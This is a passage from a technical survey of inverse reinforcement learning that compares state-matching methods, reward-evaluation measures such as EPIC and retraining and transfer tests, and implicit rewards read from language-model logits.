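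A more basic limitation of state matching is that different policies can visit the same states equally often, as *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019), the source of f-MAX, points out in a footnote. In the two-state example, an expert that always alternates between A and B makes one discounted visit to each, and so does an agent that presses buttons at random. f-IRL would give both states the same reward, and its learner would press at random. GAIfO can distinguish the two policies because the alternating expert never moves from A to A. Torabi and colleagues make the same criticism of state matching for cyclic tasks, such as walking. The limitation matters less for a robot whose state includes velocities, since these largely determine the next position.

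This limitation also affects f-IRL's guarantee. Ni and colleagues prove that the method recovers a state-only reward up to a constant, but the proof assumes that the learned reward produces the expert's policy. Matching the expert's state visits ensures this only if the expert is soft-optimal for a state-only reward. In that case, the learner and the expert must both follow the single policy that has the highest entropy among all policies with the same state visits.

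### Matching features without a reward function

Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, match states without storing a reward function at all. Their method, SFM, learns successor features, which are the discounted totals of state features φ(s) that the agent can expect from a given state and action. It averages them over starting states to get the agent's totals, ψ_π, and computes the expert's totals, ψ_E, directly from the demonstrations. The difference defines a temporary reward:

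r(s) = φ(s) · (ψ_E − ψ_π)

The successor features also give the Q-function for this reward, so the policy can improve without a separate critic. The method simultaneously trains the network that produces the base features, for example to help predict the next state from the current state and action.

In the two-state example, with one feature for each state, ψ_E is (0.878, 1.122) and a random learner has ψ_π = (1, 1). The temporary reward is therefore −0.122 in A and 0.122 in B, which is again the first step of dual ascent. Dual ascent adds each difference to its stored reward, whereas SFM discards it after updating the policy. The policy has to change gradually, because a learner that fully maximised this reward would always press R and visit B more often than the expert does. Once the learner matches the expert exactly, the reward is zero everywhere, so SFM leaves no reward to reuse.

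SFM works well for imitation. Jain and colleagues tested it with a single demonstration and ten random seeds on ten tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, where the maximum return is 1,000. The table shows their results, averaged over the tasks for each simulated body.

| Method | Expert actions | Cheetah (2 tasks) | Quadruped (4) | Walker (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFM | No | 797 | 793 | 834 |
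| GAIfO | No | 831 | 564 | 709 |
| Moment matching (discriminator on states) | No | 839 | 630 | 511 |
| OPOLO (transition discriminator and inverse dynamics) | No | 833 | 315 | 801 |
| IQ-Learn | Yes | 4 | 240 | 63 |
| Behavioural cloning | Yes | 224 | 168 | 67 |

SFM's advantage is largest on the quadruped. SFM is also less sensitive than GAIfO to the choice of policy optimiser. When Jain and colleagues replaced the optimiser TD7 with the weaker TD3, GAIfO's average on the quadruped fell from 564 to 289, while SFM's rose slightly to 826.

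The quadruped results also suggest that inverse dynamics models are hard to learn for some bodies. OPOLO did well on the other two bodies but poorly on the quadruped, which Jain and colleagues attribute to OPOLO's inverse dynamics model. SFM's average on the quadruped dropped to 155 when it learned its features by predicting actions from pairs of states. Al-Hafez and colleagues report no such problem with Ant, another four-legged robot, so the difficulty probably depends on the simulation and training setup.

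In SFM, matching the expert's features is guaranteed to match its return if the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, but learned features might not satisfy this condition. Like f-IRL, SFM also fails to capture alternating behaviour, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't solve the problem of exploring to find the expert's states.

### Learning a reward before the policy

The reward in GAIfO and SFM changes whenever the learner's behaviour changes. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, avoid this by learning the reward from the expert's transitions alone, before they train a policy. Their method borrows a technique from image generation:

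1. Add random noise of various sizes σ to the expert's transitions (s,s').
2. Train an energy network so that its gradient at each noisy transition points back towards the original one.
3. Freeze the network and use its output as the reward, with higher values for transitions closer to the expert's.
4. Train the policy with a large σ at first. Switch to a smaller σ when the average reward has risen enough, and switch back if it falls too far.

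NEAR produces a family of explicit rewards on transitions, one for each noise level σ. With a large σ, the reward is smooth and gives some guidance far from the demonstrations, while a small σ makes it describe the expert's motion more precisely. Because these rewards do not depend on the learner, they cannot become constant when the learner succeeds.

Ideally, the energy equals the logarithm of how often the expert makes a transition, apart from the noise and an added constant. This differs from a discriminator's reward, which compares the expert with the learner. An agent that maximises the energy without an entropy bonus seeks out the expert's most common transitions instead of reproducing the full range of the expert's behaviour. In the two-state example, such an agent would always move to B.

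Adding the usual entropy bonus removes most of this error, but not all. The logarithm of a transition's frequency is log π plus the logarithm of how often the expert visits the first state. In the example, log π written as a function of s and s' is the true reward plus shaping, and the visit term adds 0.25 to B's advantage over A because the expert is in B more often. The agent therefore moves to B with probability 0.651, compared with the expert's 0.622.

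On humanoid locomotion and martial arts, NEAR performed comparably to the adversarial method AMP on several measures. The two were also close in the later comparison with Trust Region IRL, where they ranked lowest. NEAR depends heavily on the range of noise levels. The largest must cover the transitions of an untrained policy, or the reward there may be meaningless. The smallest must be small enough to distinguish the expert's motion from a rough approximation of it.

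## Testing a recovered reward by retraining and transfer

Most of the scores so far measure the learner's policy, which can be good even when the recovered reward is wrong. Researchers check the reward itself by comparing it with the true reward or by training a new agent on it, preferably in an environment where actions have different effects.

### Correlation with the true reward

In a simulated benchmark the experimenter knows the true reward, so the quickest check is to score the same behaviour under the true and recovered rewards and compute the correlation. For IQ-Learn, Garg and colleagues report correlations of 0.67 on Pong, 0.92 on LunarLander, and 0.99 on Hopper and CartPole. On Hopper, where they correlated episode totals, GAIL reached 0.90 and SQIL 0.72. They conclude that IQ-Learn's rewards are almost linear in the true ones and therefore suitable for IRL.

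GAIL's correlation of 0.90 is a reason to distrust the test, because in theory GAIL's reward becomes the same everywhere as the learner improves. Episode length may explain part of this correlation. On CartPole, the true reward is 1 for every step until the episode ends, so a correlation only makes sense for episode totals. A constant positive reward would then have a correlation of 1. Hopper's episodes also end when the robot falls, so longer episodes tend to collect more of almost any positive reward.

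The other problem is shaping, which over a long episode adds only −Φ(s₀) to the discounted return. If every episode starts in the same state, this term is constant and does not affect the correlation. The table compares log π with the true reward in the two-state example, for an agent that presses buttons at random.

| Quantity compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Rewards at single steps | 0 |
| Discounted returns, random starting state | 0.50 |
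| Discounted returns, fixed starting state | 1 |
| Undiscounted totals over 100 steps, random starting state | 0.99 |
| The same totals after swapping the buttons' effects | −0.99 |

The 0.99 arises because each press of R puts the agent in B one step later, so the number of R presses nearly equals the number of visits to B. After the swap, each press of R puts the agent in A instead. A reward can therefore match IQ-Learn's Hopper score and still favor the wrong actions under new dynamics.

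Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) show in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that random starting states make the measure even less reliable, because large shaping terms at those states can push the correlation between any two rewards towards 1 or −1.

### Removing the shaping first

Gleave and colleagues propose a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which removes shaping before it compares two rewards. It first replaces each reward R with a canonical form:

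C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')]

Here S and S' are independent random states and A is a random action, all drawn from distributions the experimenter chooses. If R contains a shaping term γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the first average contributes −γΦ(s') and the second contributes Φ(s), so the shaping term cancels. The leftover constants also cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over transitions drawn from a chosen coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance, √((1−ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling, and 1 for opposite rewards.

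In the two-state example, with uniform distributions, the true reward becomes

r(s) + 0.5r(s') − r(s) − 0.25 = 0.5r(s') − 0.25

which is 0.25 for moving to B and −0.25 for moving to A. Log π becomes 0.25 for pressing R and −0.25 for pressing L. In the original environment these are the same four numbers, and after the swap they have opposite signs. The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward for three coverage distributions.

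| Reward | Original transitions | Transitions after the swap | All combinations of state, button and next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, state-only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IQ-Learn, weak penalty, stored per state and action | 0 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Log π | 0 | 1 | 0.71 |

IQ-Learn's reward would have the same distances as log π if it were computed as Q(s,a) − γV(s') at the actual next state, because the two would then differ only by shaping.

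The comparison therefore has to remove the shaping and also include transitions that the training environment did not allow. Even then, an EPIC distance of 0 does not guarantee the same behaviour, because EPIC ignores the reward's scale, which affects the soft-optimal policy.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward, even under new dynamics. The loss is at most

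16K‖R‖₂ · D_EPIC / (1−γ)

where ‖R‖₂ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward and K is large if the optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The bound is very loose. With uniform coverage of the two-state example, it is about 181 times the distance, although no policy there can fall more than 1 short of the best return. The distance would have to be below 0.006 for the bound to rule anything out.

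#### Which transitions to compare

To test how much coverage matters, Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for the maze from Fu and colleagues' experiments. Mirage equals the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 on an expert's transitions, 0.017 on a random agent's, and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. The distance was largest on the mixture because it included agents that got around the wall and then strayed from the goal.

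*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. EPIC's canonical form averages over randomly paired states, so it includes transitions that no agent could make. The paper's alternative, DARD, accounts for the environment's dynamics, which makes sense for judging a reward in a known environment. But a transfer test involves transitions that used to be impossible, which is why Gleave and colleagues include them. In the two-state example, a comparison limited to the original transitions would give log π a perfect score.

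*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with the related problem of comparing rewards from only a few sampled transitions.

*STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's kind is "sound". Roughly, a distance is sound if a small value guarantees a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. The two-state example shows how this guarantee can fail. Suppose each button leads to the wrong state 10% of the time, and one reward gives 1 in B while another gives −1 in B. Both rewards also include a bonus of 9 when a button leads to the wrong state and a penalty of 1 when it doesn't. These extra terms average zero for every action, so they don't affect behaviour, and the two rewards still favour opposite states. But the extra terms dominate the correlation between the rewards, so the EPIC distance is only 0.08.

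All these distances need a true reward to compare with. Where there is none, Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with each other, reasoning that a result several methods agree on is more likely to be right. This only helps if the methods make different mistakes. In the two-state example, IQ-Learn and an explicit learner with one parameter per state-action pair agree closely even though both are wrong.

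### Retraining from scratch

The retraining test freezes the learned reward and trains a new policy on it. It does not require a canonical form, and it checks whether the reward can guide an agent that starts out behaving nothing like the expert. A good reward can fail the test if the reinforcement-learning algorithm does not optimise it successfully, so it helps to run the same algorithm on the true reward for comparison.

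Gleave and colleagues retrained agents in the original maze and in a version with the wall moved. The returns are averages over nine seeds.

| Reward | EPIC distance, mixed coverage | Policy trained alongside the reward | Retrained, original maze | Retrained, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.026 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.057 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
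| AIRL, state-only | 0.404 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.894 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.397 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

AIRL's own policies did as well as agents trained on the true reward, but its rewards failed even in the maze where it learned them. Gleave and colleagues suggest that these rewards were reasonable on the transitions AIRL's final policy made and poor elsewhere. The comparison with the two methods above AIRL is not quite fair, since those methods learned from reward labels or comparisons based on the true reward, which are much more informative than demonstrations.

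Explicit rewards on states have done better. Ni and colleagues trained new soft actor-critic agents on rewards learned from one demonstration. With f-IRL's rewards, the agents reached 93% of the expert's return on Hopper, 88% on Walker2d, 102% on Half-Cheetah and 82% on Ant. With maximum-entropy IRL's rewards, they reached 93%, 92%, 96% and 79%. Most of these scores are close to those of the original learners. The main exception is maximum-entropy IRL on Ant, where the original learner had reached only 54%.

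Ni and colleagues also learned a reward for spreading out evenly over a room, then used it as a shaping potential in a new task that was hard to explore, where it helped agents find the goal. Because the reward serves only as a potential, errors in it can slow learning but cannot change the optimal policy.

A reward can pass the retraining test in the original environment without being the expert's. In the two-state example, an agent retrained on log π reproduces the expert exactly. Only a change in dynamics can reveal the error, and the change has to be big enough. Swapping the buttons makes the error obvious. But if each button instead leads to the wrong state 10% of the time, an agent trained on the true reward moves to B with probability 0.579, and an agent trained on log π does so with probability 0.598. The second agent even collects slightly more return.

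### The 2026 comparison

Diwan and colleagues ran both retraining and transfer tests on Trust Region IRL, AIRL and NEAR. They froze each learned reward and trained new policies on it with PPO, using different random seeds from the original training. For the transfer tests, they flipped the maze, shortened and disabled the ant's front legs, and gave the Half-Cheetah either a constant 5 m/s headwind or Martian gravity. A random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1. The ± figures show the spread between runs.

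| Task | Method | Training | Retraining | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | Trust Region IRL | 1.03 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.001 |
| | AIRL | 0.45 ± 0.12 | 0.35 ± 0.07 | 0.06 ± 0.64 |
| | NEAR | 0.28 ± 0.09 | 0.28 ± 0.09 | 0.29 ± 0.13 |
| Ant | Trust Region IRL | 0.91 ± 0.17 | 0.63 ± 0.09 | 0.89 ± 0.12 |
| | AIRL | 0.59 ± 0.25 | 0.10 ± 0.13 | 0.42 ± 0.25 |
| | NEAR | 0.46 ± 0.29 | 0.46 ± 0.29 | 0.33 ± 0.18 |
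| Half-Cheetah | Trust Region IRL | 0.83 ± 0.19 | 0.70 ± 0.24 | Wind 0.63 ± 0.29, gravity 0.30 ± 0.13 |
| | AIRL | 0.39 ± 0.14 | 0.08 ± 0.28 | Wind 0.16 ± 0.25, gravity −0.10 ± 0.06 |
| | NEAR | 0.09 ± 0.28 | 0.09 ± 0.28 | Wind 0.10 ± 0.18, gravity −0.06 ± 0.12 |
| Hopper | Trust Region IRL | 0.49 ± 0.16 | 0.36 ± 0.13 | – |
| | AIRL | 0.68 ± 0.11 | 0.12 ± 0.11 | – |
| | NEAR | 0.22 ± 0.09 | 0.22 ± 0.09 | – |

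NEAR's first two columns are identical because it fixes its reward before it trains any policy.

Trust Region IRL has the best average in every retraining and transfer test. It also has the best training score on every task except Hopper, where AIRL imitated the expert better. But AIRL's Hopper score fell from 0.68 to 0.12 on retraining, the clearest case in the table of a good policy with an unusable reward.

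The results for Trust Region IRL are good but uneven. In theory its policy is optimal for its stored reward, so retraining on that reward should reproduce the training score. It nearly does in the maze, but on Ant the score drops from 0.91 to 0.63. Surprisingly, the same reward scores 0.89 on the disabled ant, and AIRL's reward also works better there than on the normal one. Diwan and colleagues do not explain this, but it suggests that these scores depend as much on how easily PPO can optimise a reward on a particular body as on whether the reward is right. In Martian gravity, even the best reward scores only 0.30.

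The comparison also gave Trust Region IRL an advantage, because Diwan and colleagues used a version whose reward is linear in features from an encoder, which restricts what the reward can represent. The restriction seems to make imitation worse, since the main version of the method scored 1.00 on Ant, 1.05 on Half-Cheetah and 0.81 on Hopper. They argue that AIRL cannot use such features because it needs the expert's specific states and actions, but when the demonstrations include those, AIRL's reward g could be a function of features too. The features could also include a penalty for actions, so this was not strictly a test of state-only rewards.

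The table lacks a useful baseline, the old policy's score in the changed environment without retraining. The old policy might do quite well in a headwind, so without that number it is hard to tell how much the reward contributed to the score of 0.63.

### Why AIRL's results disagree

On the disabled ant, AIRL's 2018 and 2026 results were similar. Its state-only reward produced 41% of the true reward's score in 2018, and AIRL scored 0.42 in 2026, though on a slightly different scale. The results conflict in the maze, where the 2018 reward was almost as good as the true one, but both later studies found that AIRL's rewards transferred badly. The spread of 0.64 around an average of 0.06 suggests that AIRL's 2026 runs had very different outcomes, and Diwan and colleagues report that only a fraction of them reached any meaningful performance.

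Poor tuning could explain some of this. AIRL's training scores in 2026 were already low, and a learner that never matched the expert has little chance of finding the right reward. But Diwan and colleagues tuned each method for each task, and they gave the adversarial methods fewer discriminator updates because that worked better. Poor tuning also can't explain the 2020 maze results, where AIRL's own policies were excellent.

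The optimiser is a less likely explanation, because Diwan and colleagues used PPO, which *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recommends for learning transferable rewards.

The reward's inputs might matter more. Diwan and colleagues describe both the state-only and the state-action version of AIRL but do not say which they tested. In the 2018 experiments, only the state-only version transferred, but it too failed in Gleave and colleagues' maze.

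Diwan and colleagues blame the new starting point. A new policy begins with random movements, and AIRL's reward may be accurate only near the behaviour of its last policy. This also fits the 2020 results. But Fu and colleagues trained new policies from scratch too, so the starting point alone cannot explain why they succeeded. They trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 iterations and used a linear reward in the continuous tasks. Both precautions should make a reward more reliable away from the final policy. The most likely explanation seems to be that the reward is accurate only locally and that differences in implementation made this problem worse. Removing the precautions one at a time could test this.

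Later papers also make the 2018 ant result look better replicated than it is. Ni and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues both list a transfer score of 130.3 for AIRL, exactly the 2018 average, so they probably copied it. For GAIL on the disabled ant, Ni and colleagues list −29.9, which is the 2018 score for the maze. The 2018 score for the ant was −58.8. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does provide independent support, since its PPO-trained rewards transferred well in both the maze and the ant.

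### Testing a reward from a Q-function

Diwan and colleagues included LS-IQ in their imitation experiments but not in their retraining or transfer tests, so their table has no reward derived from a Q-function. Chen and colleagues state that such rewards transfer less well than explicit ones, but they base this on earlier work. In their own transfer test, landing a simulated spacecraft in random wind, they tried only their explicit method, PIRO. It landed the spacecraft successfully in most of the cases they show.

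Zeng and colleagues did test IQ-Learn. They used demonstrations from a normal ant in two ways. For reward transfer, they learned a reward on the normal ant, then used it to train a new policy on the disabled ant. For data transfer, they ran the whole imitation method on the disabled ant.

| Method | Reward transfer | Data transfer |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | −1.04 | −11.78 |
| AIRL | 130.3 | −5.39 |
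| f-IRL | 156.45 | 188.85 |
| ML-IRL, state-only | 187.69 | 221.51 |
| True reward | 320.15 | 320.15 |

For f-IRL and ML-IRL, learning again from the old demonstrations worked better than reusing the old reward. Anyone who still has the demonstrations and can train in the new environment may therefore not need the old reward.

IQ-Learn failed completely, and Zeng and colleagues attribute this to a reward that depends on the expert's actions and the original dynamics. The theory predicts such a failure. If they computed the reward from the Q-function and the disabled ant's next states, retraining would reproduce the old policy. They do not say how they computed it or whether they tried the state-only objective.

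Another, simpler possibility is that the version of IQ-Learn that Zeng and colleagues tested for transfer never learned to walk properly. They found its training unstable, and in their imitation comparison they could not reproduce its published score on the standard Ant task, so they reported the original paper's score instead. Retraining on IQ-Learn's reward with the normal ant would show whether the reward failed to transfer or was bad to begin with, but they do not report that test.

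## Rewards implicit in language models trained on demonstrations

On a robot, computing a reward from a Q-function requires the next state, which has to come from the environment or a learned model. In text generation, the next state can be computed directly. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this as an MDP in which the state is the text so far, including the prompt, and the action is the next token. Each action appends its token to the text, so the dynamics are deterministic and don't need to be learned, and the MDP lacks only a reward.

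Developers commonly fine-tune a language model on demonstrations by behavioural cloning, maximising the probability of every token in a set of example responses. The network gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. A soft-optimal policy's action probabilities depend on its soft Q-values in the same way, so one can read the logits as a soft Q-function.

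Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, prove that logits trained this way solve an offline version of IQ-Learn's objective. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove a similar equivalence. Both results rest on the fact that IQ-Learn without a reward penalty reduces to cloning. With γ = 1, the inverse Bellman operator then gives

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s') = log π(a|s) + V(s) − V(s')

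Here s' is the text s with token a appended, and V(s) is the log of the sum of the exponentials of the logits after s. A single forward pass over a response produces all of these numbers.

### A three-token response

Suppose the prompt is "The sky is" and the response consists of "very", "blue" and an end-of-text token. For simplicity, assume that only two tokens are possible at each step. After the prompt, the logits are 1 for "very" and 2 for "blue". After "very", they are 3 for "blue" and 1 for "grey". After "very blue", they are 2 for the end-of-text token and 1 for "today". A finished text has a value of 0.

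| Text so far | Next token | Logit | V(s) | log π | Reward | Reward with shifted logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sky is | very | 1 | 2.313 | −1.313 | −2.127 | −4.127 |
| The sky is very | blue | 3 | 3.127 | −0.127 | 0.687 | 2.687 |
| The sky is very blue | (end) | 2 | 2.313 | −0.313 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Total | | | | −1.753 | 0.560 | 0.560 |

The last column shows the result of adding 2 to both logits that follow "very". All the probabilities stay the same, so the model writes the same text and fits the demonstrations equally well. But the reward for "very" falls by 2 and the reward for "blue" rises by 2. This is potential shaping again, and fine-tuning does not favor either column.

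The total reward for a response is more informative than the per-token rewards because the value terms telescope, leaving the log-probability of the whole response plus V(prompt), which is the same for every response to that prompt. If the expert is soft-optimal, its demonstrations determine how much better one response to a prompt is than another, but not how to divide the reward among tokens.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) describes a related problem with implicit process reward models, which score the steps of a solution. Training fits only the total score of a complete response to a correct or incorrect label. Users then use the model to score partial responses, even though the labels never directly constrained those scores.

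### Restricting the reward to states

For language models, a state-only reward is as general as a reward on states and actions, because each new state contains the action that produced it. For example, choosing the token "very" after "The sky is" produces the state "The sky is very", so a reward for choosing "very" can instead be given one step later as a reward for the resulting text.

The restriction doesn't remove shaping either. Decomposability requires chains of states with shared predecessors to link all the states. But every text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token, so two texts are linked only if they differ in just their last token. "The sky is very" is linked to "The sky is blue", for example, but not to "The sky is very blue".

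The remaining shaping lowers the reward of an unfinished text by some number c and raises the reward of each of its one-token continuations by c. Every response that passes through the text also passes through exactly one of the continuations, so no response's total reward changes. The last column of the table shows the result for the text "The sky is very" with c = 2. The value of c can be chosen separately for each unfinished text.

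One restriction that works is to give no reward until the text is finished. This rules out moving reward between unfinished texts, so the reward is undetermined only by an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

The ambiguity does less harm in text than on a robot. Appending a token always has the same effect, so the dynamics never change in a way that could make a shaped reward favour the wrong response. The ambiguity still matters to anyone who wants to know which token was a mistake, or who uses a different discount factor from the original.

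The difference between rewarding states and rewarding actions matters more when a language model uses tools. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that the text then includes random observations from the environment as well as the model's own tokens. The dynamics can also change, for example if a command works differently on another computer. Since the text so far contains every command, a reward on it can still favour typing a particular command over achieving its result. To avoid this, the reward would have to depend on something that excludes the commands, such as the final contents of a file.

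### Ranking responses

*Generalist Reward Models* tests the implicit reward on RM-Bench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is better. The reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was higher for the better response 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained for the purpose. Asking the same language model to judge the responses gave at most 64.6%.

This average is impressive for a reward that needs no training, but accuracy varied widely, from 91.2% on safety and 84.7% on chat to 56.7% on maths and 53.2% on code. On the pairs the benchmark classes as hard, it was 49.4%, about the same as guessing. The model is also an "Instruct" version, whose training went beyond predicting the next token, so the result doesn't show what demonstrations alone would achieve.

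*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) found that ordinary fine-tuning gave a useless reward. The paper compared fine-tuning with IQ-Learn, whose penalty on squared rewards ties together the logit levels that fine-tuning leaves free. It measured the rank correlation between the total reward of each response that a model generated on the validation set and the response's score on a standard metric for the task.

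| Task | Score | IQ-Learn | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising posts (TLDR) | ROUGE-1 (word overlap with a reference) | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| English–German translation (WMT22) | BLEU (phrase overlap with a reference) | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| School maths (GSM8k) | Correct answer, with a calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |

These results are compatible with those on RM-Bench. RM-Bench compares two responses to the same prompt, so V(prompt) cancels. The correlations pool responses to different prompts, so the arbitrary level of V(prompt) can outweigh everything else.

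The penalty may not fully explain IQ-Learn's better correlations. This version of IQ-Learn also trained on some of the model's own responses, and Wulfmeier and colleagues found that these were important for consistent correlations across tasks. The totals might also partly reflect response length, as they might have on Hopper.

The model's own responses helped less with imitation. They made the generated text more varied, but barely improved accuracy on GSM8k. Wulfmeier and colleagues attribute this to a language model's inability to delete a wrong token, whereas a robot that strays from the expert's path can learn to return to it. Generating the responses also slowed training. On the largest T5 model tested, it added 1.82 seconds to an IQ-Learn update that already took 1.36, compared with 1.03 for ordinary fine-tuning.

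### Training on the implicit reward

Training a model with its own log-probabilities as the reward would not change it under the usual entropy bonus, because the soft-optimal policy for the reward log π is π itself. Any change must come from removing or shrinking the bonus, which pushes the model towards its most probable responses.

In *Generalist Reward Models*, reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B's own implicit reward raised its average score on five maths benchmarks from 33.0% to 38.8%. The paper attributes the gain to correcting the compounding errors of behaviour cloning. It proves that the model's shortfall from the expert grows at most linearly with response length after reinforcement learning, whereas the paper's bound for the cloned model grows quadratically.

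But these are upper bounds, and a model with a tighter bound isn't necessarily better. The theorem also assumes that reinforcement learning maximises return without an entropy bonus. Under the theory's assumptions, even a perfect copy of the expert could gain from this training, because it would stop making the expert's random mistakes. This makes sense for maths, where most of the variation in a solution might be error, but less for creative writing.

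Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, report the expected problem in writing tasks. Training on log π made the text more predictable and formulaic, which they call triviality bias. Their correction adds a term to the reward:

k · (1 − π_s)^λ · log(π_s/π_b)

where π_s is the fine-tuned model's probability for the token, π_b is the probability before fine-tuning, and k and λ are constants. The term rewards tokens that fine-tuning made more likely, but gives little weight to tokens that are already almost certain.

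Training a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model with the plain log π reward improved eight of its nine writing scores, and the corrected reward beat the plain one on all nine. The literature and arts score was 63.1 after fine-tuning, 64.6 with the plain reward and 67.8 with the corrected one. Triviality bias therefore seems to have reduced the benefit of the plain reward without eliminating it. Other language models assigned the scores, so their preferences may have affected the results.

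Using log π as the reward also causes termination bias, because log-probabilities are never positive, so each additional token can only lower the total. An entropy bonus would offset this on average, because a token's expected log-probability under the model equals minus the entropy.

*Beyond Imitation* deals with this by subtracting the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning. Its experiments used 100,000 demonstrations and four pretrained models. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the resulting model's responses to the fine-tuned model's on the AlpacaEval benchmark, with each tie counted as half a win.

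| Model | Full method | Keeping the value terms | Without the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.0% | 46.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 53.9% | 44.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 63.5% | 50.6% |

In theory the value terms should not change the optimal policy, but in practice they added noise. Removing the checkpoint hurt performance much more. The theory justifies using log π as a shaped version of the expert's reward. But the checkpoint's log-probability is not a shaping term, and subtracting it changes which policy is optimal. The resulting reward is closer to a measure of what the model learned in the second half of fine-tuning.

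Giving the same total reward only at the end of the response also worked less well, reducing the AlpacaEval win rate from 60.6% to 57.9% for Llama and from 61.0% to 46.6% for Mistral. The division of reward between tokens can therefore affect how well a model learns, even though the demonstrations do not determine that division.

### Implicit and explicit reward models

The difference between two models' log-probabilities is also the usual form of an implicit reward in preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of better and worse responses and increases log(π/π_ref) for the better response relative to the worse, where π_ref is normally the starting model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) notes that the log-difference between almost any two models can be read as a reward, but that the many very improbable tokens cause problems in practice.

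An explicit reward model instead adds a linear layer that turns the network's internal representation of a response into a score. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds with the same preference data, loss function and starting models. The table shows how often each kind ranked a pair of responses correctly, averaged over six language models of up to 8 billion parameters.

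| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Other maths responses | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better than the implicit ones on new wording, but worse when they moved from chat to maths and code. In a smaller experiment that isolated the effect of wording, both kinds learned to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the responses, the explicit models were still always right, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

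They attribute this to the implicit reward's dependence on particular tokens. The dependence is clearest when responses are one token long and only the network's last layer is trainable. That layer has a separate set of weights for each token, and a training pair changes only the weights of its own two tokens. The relative reward of two tokens that never appear in training therefore does not change. An explicit reward model uses the same weights for every response, so it can generalise to new tokens whose internal representations are similar to those of tokens seen in training.

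Another common explanation is that an implicit model has a harder task because it must also learn to generate good responses. Razin and colleagues tested this with the problem of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is much harder to find than to check. The implicit models identified 99.3% of the correct routes in new test pairs but generated none.

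Dependence on wording resembles the preference for pressing R in the two-state example but has a different cause. Implicit and explicit reward models could both in principle represent the right ranking, and the gap between them comes from how they generalise. Razin and colleagues trained their reward models on preferences, so their results may not carry over fully to rewards learned from demonstrations.

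### Explicit rewards from demonstrations

Recent methods also learn explicit rewards for language models from demonstrations, and they differ in how much text they score at a time. *rePIRL* (2026) learns a reward for each token of an expert's reasoning, while *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) can score tokens, longer intervals or whole responses. Because of the tree structure, the demonstrations do not determine how a token-level reward divides credit among tokens, so the division depends on the method. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic to distinguish the expert's answers from the model's, and *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) also learns from reference answers, without the expert's reasoning.

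*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) restricts the reward's inputs much further. Its method, PARED, describes each response by eight features: its length, its mix of topics, and another language model's scores for its helpfulness and harmlessness. A classifier learns to use these features to distinguish demonstrations from the model's own responses, and the log of the classifier's output is the reward.

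They compared PARED with DPO, using the demonstrations as the better responses and the model's own as the worse ones. This is close to a direct comparison of explicit and implicit rewards learned from the same demonstrations. GPT-5.1 wrote the 4,000 demonstrations for either adults or children. The table shows how often a judge preferred each method's responses to those of the original Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct model, excluding ties.

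| Method | Starting from the original model | Starting from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
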